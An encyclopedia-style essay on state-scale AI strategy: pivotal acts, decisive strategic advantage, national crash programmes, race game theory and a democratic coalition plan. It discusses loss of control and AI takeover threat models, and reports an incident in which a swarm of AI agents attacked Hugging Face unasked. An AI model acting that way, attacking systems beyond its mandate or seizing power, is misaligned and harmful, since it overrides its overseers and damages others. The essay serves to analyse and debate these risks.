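# National AI Dominance and Mutual Sabotage as State-Scale Pivotal Acts

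## Pivotal acts, pivotal processes and decisive strategic advantage

Since 2024, writers on security have proposed national dominance and mutual sabotage as strategies for governments that expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become a decisive source of power and possibly a threat to human survival. A state seeking dominance would run a crash programme to build the most powerful AI first, then use its lead to keep every rival from catching up. Under mutual sabotage, which its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable the AI projects involved. Other strategists want states to enforce a worldwide halt or prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough.

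Writers on AI risk had for years discussed actions on this scale, which they called "pivotal acts", though they mostly pictured an AI developer acting, with or without government support. The vocabulary of the newer plans comes partly from that discussion and partly from Cold War nuclear strategy.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used the phrase in a sketch of its strategy (MIRI, 2017). Reasoning backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI argued that people must first work out what such a future would look like, which nobody can yet say with much confidence. They need a stable period to do this, because people who make irreversible decisions under heavy time pressure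 will probably make them very badly, and that stable period can begin only after the acute risk period ends.

The first step can be narrow in scope, even if it takes a lot of force. MIRI expected that a project with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, could end the period by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. It wanted the AI to have only the capabilities the job required, because each extra one would make the system harder to align, or keep to its developers' intentions. MIRI described this as its most likely route to success, but said that no existing project met the conditions for it.

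In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the period will not simply pass. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Building a dangerous system therefore takes fewer and fewer resources, which brings it within reach of weaker actors. Yudkowsky claims that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could too. He gives no derivation for this figure, but the argument needs only the direction of the trend. A leader's caution achieves little if a careless developer catches up soon afterwards. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Building something weak and harmless doesn't help either.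 Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop anyone else from building the dangerous machine six months later.

The case for a pivotal act depends mainly on two premises. The first is that a single badly built AI system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. MIRI holds this view firmly, and its research scientists expect smarter-than-human AI to bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Critics have more to say about the second premise, that protection will not keep pace with the spread of the technology. Some expect well-behaved AI systems to shorten the dangerous period gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. Others point to nuclear power stations, where engineers get most of their safety from many layers of protection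 and very little from any single heroic intervention. If these critics are right, the acute risk period could end without any event that people at the time would recognise as its end.

### Acts and processes

A pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually by one actor with powerful AI, that ends the acute risk period. The stock example in *AGI Ruin* is "burn all GPUs", in which someone builds an AI and uses it only to destroy the world's advanced chips, by releasing tiny self-replicating machines that find and melt them. Yudkowsky does not advocate this. The machines would have to work safely in the open, across the whole planet, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because it slightly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need, and because every real candidate he knows of lies outside the range of policies that respectable politics will consider.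 This lets him discuss how much power is required without defending a plan.

Yudkowsky's main point is the scale of the act. He denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", in which an AI too weak to be dangerous stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that people cannot do this today without such an AI because the actors they would have to stop are roughly as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped.

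That last step looks different for a government. A great power has armed forces, intelligence services and control over exports, so it could attempt by ordinary means some of what a laboratory could attempt only with superhuman AI. MIRI itself now looks to states, and its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* set the goal of persuading the major powers to end work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, worldwide.

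In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed pivotal processes as an alternative to pivotal acts. He agreed that humanity needs to pivot onto a safer path but objected to relying on one agent for the whole pivot. A pivotal process reaches the same end through many actors and steps, without one actor imposing it. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed different parts of it in their own jurisdictions, even though the hardware might be identical.

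Critch preferred pivotal processes to pivotal acts because of what happens before an act is carried out. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy everyone else's chips frightens its competitors, who then rush to carry out their own pivotal acts first. It also has to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its managers have reason to worry about what those people might do next. A pivotal process can proceed piecemeal and causes less alarm. Critch claimed only that attempting the coordination was safer and more practical, not that humanity would succeed at it.

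Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded mild because Critch had left it vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and somebody would have to decide what to do to a country that refused. Others objected that additional actors and steps slow down the most careful projects while the careless ones carry on, so a process could be less likely to cause a disaster but also more likely to be too slow to prevent one. Neither reply shows that one actor must do everything, but dividing the work among several actors does not remove the coercion. This matters for any scheme in which several governments enforce a rule on the rest.

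People use "pivotal act" in different ways. An early definition covered any action that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later, and a later one covered good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability. Under either definition, an act could qualify without ending the danger. In one example, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. They would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail, but their chances would be far better. Many people use the term more narrowly, for shutting down all competing AI projects. Others also count a delay. One of them argued that if catastrophe were otherwise six months to two years away, destroying the world's chip factories and gaining ten years would be pivotal, because it would multiply the time for alignment research by five to twenty.

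A delay should count as pivotal only if something makes use of it. Six years is enough if somebody has a plan that will produce a safe outcome in that time. Without such a plan, the same danger returns later. The strict definition, under which a pivotal act ends the acute risk period, suits the strategies of states better than the looser ones because it distinguishes a plan that removes the danger from one that postpones it for five years. Its drawback is that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

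### Decisive strategic advantage

The newer plans also descend from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals completely, or in Bostrom's words, to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could use this lead to end the acute risk period or simply to rule. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the era, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry also notes that a state able to devastate its rivals does not yet dominate them, and may first need to be safe from their present and future attacks.

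The atomic bomb shows how hard the definition is to apply. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year of its nuclear monopoly and kept replenishing its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities would therefore not have crippled it, even if the bombers had got through its air defences, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third observed that a government offered even odds of world supremacy and ruin would probably decline the bet. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but the exchange separates two questions that the definition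 combines, whether a lead is sufficient and whether its holder would dare to rely on it.

The productivity gain an actor needs also depends on its starting size. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He noted that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A large state would need a far smaller multiple because it starts with a sizeable share of world output.

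Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might provide a decisive strategic advantage. According to the Oxford Martin School's page on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on anything gorillas do.

A modest lead might become decisive through intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Human researchers take years to train and need sleep, whereas a developer can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. If each generation of systems produces a better one in less time, a rival that starts a few months behind could end up too far behind to catch up. It is uncertain how far this would go, because research also needs experiments and computing power. Christiano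 said in Grace's reading group that very fast changes in capability could give a decisive advantage, particularly if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Recursion also removes people from work where they might have noticed that something was wrong. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. Some writers therefore apply Bostrom's term to AIs themselves. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), asks when AIs would have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. If a government won a race to superintelligence, its AI might therefore hold the advantage instead of the government.

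### Deterrence

A state that fears a rival's lead can race the rival or try to deter it. Deterrence works by changing what the rival expects to happen if it acts, and it comes in two forms.

Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail. In the mid-1970s the United States briefly operated Safeguard, a battery of nuclear-armed interceptor missiles in North Dakota, to defend nearby missile silos. A Soviet planner hoping to destroy the missiles in those silos would have had to consider that enough of them might survive to make the attack fail.

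Deterrence by punishment discourages an action by threatening whoever takes it with harm beyond the action's failure. Britain, for example, keeps a submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. Its crew could not stop an attack on British cities, but they could destroy the attacker's cities afterwards. A well-known weakness of such threats is that they would be carried out only after deterrence had failed, when retaliation could no longer save anyone, so the attacker has to believe that the victim would retaliate anyway. A defender who can block an attack, by contrast, has a clear reason to do so.

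Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment in both directions. Each of two nuclear powers can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker with its surviving weapons, chiefly those on submarines and in hardened silos. Neither gains by striking first, and neither has to strike early for fear of losing its arsenal. The balance depends on both populations remaining exposed, so a very good defence on one side would upset it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences. The balance also depends on each side being able to tell who attacked, and on leaders who would rather survive than win. Because the weapons remain in place, the arrangement has to hold every year.

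### Four questions for any proposal

Plans to end or hold off the acute risk period differ in technology and politics, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Who decides? The choice might fall to a company, a head of government, an alliance or a body in which most states have a vote, and the person who gives the order may not be the one who judged that the danger was real.

2. Do those affected consent? Destroying chips or closing laboratories takes property and prospects from people who may not share the planners' view of the risk, and a state that dominates all others governs, in effect, people who never chose it.

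3. Does the danger end, or does it return later? Chip factories can reopen, and algorithms go on improving in the meantime. Even after the burning of all GPUs, somebody would have to keep engineers from designing a new chip that the machines failed to recognise.

4. What happens if the plan fails halfway? The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers an early AGI that cannot make chip-melting machines and has to rely on hacking rival projects, followed by elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. So weak an attempt could fail, or could escalate to nuclear conflict.

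## A national crash programme to build superintelligence first

A state could seek a decisive strategic advantage by building superintelligence before anyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that the United States would have some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps run through contracts like those it has with aircraft and missile makers. He wanted that project to build superintelligence first.

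### From automated research to a nonproliferation regime

The plan starts with an AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner thought developers could plausibly have one by 2027, along with enough chips to run millions of copies of it day and night. He estimated that these copies could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. At that speed, an intelligence recursion would take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence before most governments had adjusted to human-level AI.

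The next step is military superiority, which Aschenbrenner illustrates with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of a very large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He put the coalition's technological lead at perhaps twenty or thirty years. If superintelligence can compress decades of weapons research into a few years, a country only a year or two ahead in AI could soon be a generation ahead in weapons. He expected this to threaten even nuclear deterrents, and wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over states without it.

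Aschenbrenner thought alignment was still unsolved, but he argued that a lead would give a project time to be cautious. A project two years ahead of its rivals could pause for several months during recursive self-improvement to work on safety, while one only two months ahead could not. He also wanted very strict security, because a rival that stole the model would immediately erase the lead.

Finally, the winner would use its position to stop others from building superintelligence, which is the step that could end the acute risk period. Once rivals could see that they had lost, the United States and its allies would offer to share the peaceful benefits and stay out of the rivals' internal affairs in return for their consent to a nonproliferation regime, which they could no longer refuse.

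### The Commission and the SCSP memorandum

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot make policy, recommended that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted solely to racing to and acquiring AGI. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, this was the report's top recommendation. Under the Commission's proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for deciding which government orders manufacturers must fill first.

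The recommendation was much narrower than Aschenbrenner's plan. It concerned AGI, did not mention superintelligence, and did not say how the government should use a lead or respond if the technology proved unsafe.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave more detail in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The memorandum recommended several parallel "moonshot" programmes, on the grounds that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware and the country could afford more than one attempt. One would be an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits come quickly. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would lead it, much like Operation Warp Speed, the government's crash programme for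 COVID-19 vaccines. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would report directly to the president for six months, and a national infrastructure bank would lend to large projects.

The memorandum also asked the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States, and to apply methods for controlling chemical, biological and radiological weapons to AGI. Most of its safety measures dealt with theft, sabotage and misuse by enemies. It had very little on the risk of an American system escaping American control. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead would give the United States time to address that risk.

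### What the race would cost the racer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that they are reasons not to race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage must also overcome nuclear deterrence and arrive so suddenly that rivals with their own projects can't keep pace.

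Under those premises, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. A full nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, but the attacker might gamble that a cyberattack or conventional strike would stay limited, since Washington would not want a nuclear exchange either. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the premise that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is close and America may lose. Aschenbrenner intended his proposed deal partly to prevent a last-minute attack, but the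 rival would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that could soon break it safely.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave engineers the least time to notice a fault. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad, and a race would require them to build it quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

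This argument is strongest against someone who is certain of both premises. A more moderate advocate could say that superintelligence would be very valuable but not decisive. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but coming second would also be less terrible, which would weaken the case for a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China, as most American politicians want, without racing to superintelligence.

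Schmidt soon opposed a single national project. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes the Commission's proposed project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could watch and missiles could reach, with chips requisitioned by the government and a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. It describes the proposal as a bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning that one state has overturned the nuclear balance and can do as it likes with the others. This goes further than the Commission's own wording.

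Hendrycks and his co-authors draw the possible results as a tree. It forks on questions such as whether the project outpaces China without being sabotaged, whether its engineers keep control of the recursion, and whether the recursion produces superintelligence or a "superweapon" that overturns the military balance. On one branch, the project gets ahead without being sabotaged and its engineers stay in control, but it produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. They call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project, and omnicide, the death of everyone, the worst foreseeable one.

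They argue for these labels without estimating how likely each branch is, so "typical" is a judgement. But the tree shows how many things have to go right. A plan with four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, succeeds only about one time in four.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are most pessimistic about the recursion itself. They consider loss of control "highly likely" if anyone starts one at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. They also fear that leaders in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more if the alternative were losing to a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather have states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them.

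Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers, look at what a lead could buy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- Misaligned systems take power.
- A small group uses well-behaved systems to seize it.
- A state that expects to lose the race starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes wear down one institution after another until society collapses.
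- People gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

Solving alignment removes only the first of these problems. Solving the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take longer to build than a secret race would allow.

Advocates of racing reply that safety research itself needs advanced AI, both as something to study and as a source of labour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. If developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to study and use each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. A good deal of safety research also consists of tests to detect when a system has become dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer who cannot pause without falling behind. Aschenbrenner would answer that a project with a long lead could pause and stay ahead.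 The disagreement is therefore about whether the lead would be long enough, and whether a government that had sacrificed so much to get it would be willing to give it up by pausing.

### The payoffs

The case for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of this kind and revise them three times. The figures show how much one state values each outcome, and only their order matters.

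| Outcome for the state | The case for racing | Adding the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner dominates | Adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last revision matters most. Before it, in the fourth column, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, and a state whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it holds back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better. The last revision raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, which gives a state a positive reason to hold back, but only if it expects its rival to do the same. Katzke and Futerman reach the same end point, which they call a trust dilemma. Anyone arguing against racing therefore has to offer some workable form of cooperation as well as list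 the dangers.

Assigning payoffs to a state also leaves open whose interests within the state count. Losing democracy would be a disaster for the state's citizens, but a leader who expected to control the superintelligence might not mind.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out more exactly when racing is rational. In their model, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country in the model will build AGI.

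The country that builds superintelligence first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

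Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by the value of being first. The right side is the added danger.

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating too raises the country's chance of being first from x to one half, and since A is larger than B, accelerating is always the better choice.

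To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that accelerating against a slower rival is worth 20 before subtracting c. If c is 10, two baseline countries get 60 each. A country that accelerates alone gets 70 and leaves the other with 30, and if both accelerate they get 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it would get by holding back. The game becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Both countries can hold back, which is better for them, or both can race, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

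Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary progress. These are C for each if both keep to the baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

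With the numbers above and c at 10, the term in square brackets is 10. The payoff per round from steady development then has to be only about 1.1 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 10 higher if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when governments think AGI is close. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once, but this works only if they can detect cheating.

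Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that the model leaves out a great deal. In it, neither country can sabotage the other. Both also agree on every number, so the model cannot represent a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. If one side believed that c was close to zero, it would accelerate regardless, and the other would then want to follow.

### If the rival will race anyway

Defenders of a crash programme can point to this last result. If China will race regardless of what the United States does, American restraint gives up the chance to build superintelligence first without removing the danger. Aschenbrenner added that an agreement to hold back would be fragile, because a small head start in rapid recursive self-improvement could be decisive and each side would fear that the other was about to break the agreement.

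RAND's version of the result depends on the assumption that one racer creates as much danger as two. Abraham and her co-authors note that relaxing this assumption would change the game. Suppose a second racer adds further harm, d, by making both countries hurry more. Accelerating against a racing rival is then rational only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds d. The value of d could be large for anyone who expects a close race to be much more dangerous than one country racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the related possibility that human extinction is substantially worse for a country than domination by its rival, in which case joining the race could be a mistake even if the rival is certain to race. They leave the matter open because they do not think any rival is certain to race.

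They argue instead that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Beijing would take an American crash programme as a sign that Washington sought dominance and that mutual restraint was not an option, so the programme could start the race it was meant to win. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to download.

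The evidence about China is mixed, but it does not show a crash programme. SCSP pointed to two Beijing research institutes that openly aim at AGI and to Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Both are compatible with a race to superintelligence, but most technological powers have research institutes and a wish to lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government could change course faster than its rivals could detect, which is a good reason to invest in intelligence and verification and to be ready to respond, but a much weaker reason to start racing first.

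### US policy by October 2026

The US government talked about winning an AI race well before it adopted anything like a crash programme. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Trump as declaring that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". In November 2025 he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research using AI and the Department of Energy's supercomputers, not to build AGI. In September 2026 Trump was still writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues) and insisting that the United States led China and would continue to do so.

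That same month his government began to treat superintelligence as a separate subject. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It therefore leaves development with competing companies, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to direct it.

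On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The force could become the headquarters of a crash programme, or it could do little more than oversee AI companies' promises. Its role will depend largely on its budget and its authority over the companies' computers. American and Chinese officials are due to hold their next exchange on superintelligence by November.

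## A lead held by a coalition of democracies

A group of democracies could hold the lead in AI instead of the United States alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper.

Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. He thought it would greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but would also give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries.

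### Turning dominance into consent

The coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits, which he called the carrot, to countries that supported its strategy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Under that programme, the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to make weapons.

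The coalition would make its offer to friendly countries first, then to others. Each new member would leave fewer partners for the countries outside, until even the coalition's worst adversaries did better by accepting the same terms. They would give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. His coalition would start recruiting much earlier than Aschenbrenner's national programme, which would offer its rivals a similar bargain only after winning.

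The timing of the offer affects how freely a country consents. Brazil or Indonesia could weigh an early offer against whatever China was offering. China, approached last, would have to choose between accepting the bargain and facing a hostile alliance with better weapons, so its consent would be much like a defeated country's consent to a peace treaty.

Corr (2025), who supports the plan, writes in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* that Beijing would have to stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr thought Beijing might lift the censorship itself in exchange for the benefits.

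The Chinese Communist Party might stand down in return for medicine and economic growth, but it has much less reason to do so if the coalition says it will use the same technology to end the party's rule. In January 2026 Amodei openly advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A coalition that dropped this aim would find it easier to get the party's agreement, but it would also give up one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting the lead.

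The offer has problems for friendly countries too. Recipients can misuse shared technology, as Atoms for Peace showed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. A coalition could reduce this risk by selling access to models that run on its own computers and cutting off any member that broke the terms, but members would then depend on whoever controlled the computers. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order gave only undefined national security concerns as its reason and covered citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, so allies have good reason to want their own models.

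Amodei's essay does not specify which countries would belong to the coalition or how they would make decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more formal arrangement: national regulation, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and two global institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy and nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

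Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, applies the same idea to competition with China. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In one scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China will not match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. The United States also gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

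In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling cheaper systems abroad. Its hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

Anthropic argues that three kinds of policy would determine which of these futures happens. It says governments should close the loopholes in their controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and promote exports of American AI.

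The argument relies mainly on chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. According to another estimate, stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to act quickly because he thought China was several years behind in mass-producing such chips, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

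According to Anthropic, Chinese companies are closer behind than their chip supply would suggest because they smuggle chips in, rent them in data centres abroad, and "distil" American models. Distilling means training their own systems on the answers of better ones, which they collect through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic put the American lead in May at several months or more. A speaker at an event recorded in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, estimated it at six to nine months, and thought it could be closer to 18 without distillation. Eighteen months would be in the middle of Anthropic's target range, but all these figures are rough.

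Anthropic would profit from all three policies, since they hold back its Chinese competitors and help it sell abroad. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't refute the company's argument. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of holding beliefs without questioning them and being unwilling to consider evidence against them.

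The paper also changes the original strategy by making the coalition more clearly American. In the favourable scenario, every leading AI developer is in the United States, while allies mostly supply chips, chipmaking machines and customers. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. An "eternal 1991" would have ended the contest, but Anthropic expects it to continue, so the democracies would have to keep renewing their lead.

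Neither scenario includes a Chinese attempt to sabotage the American lead or an American company losing control of its own system. Amodei addressed the danger of losing control four months later.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Amodei had already begun to ask for more restraint at home. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside testing of powerful models and for government authority to block those that posed an unacceptable risk (described in Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

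Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

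He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
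- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2024 Amodei had wanted the coalition to scale quickly. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He did not propose to halt training, and he still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

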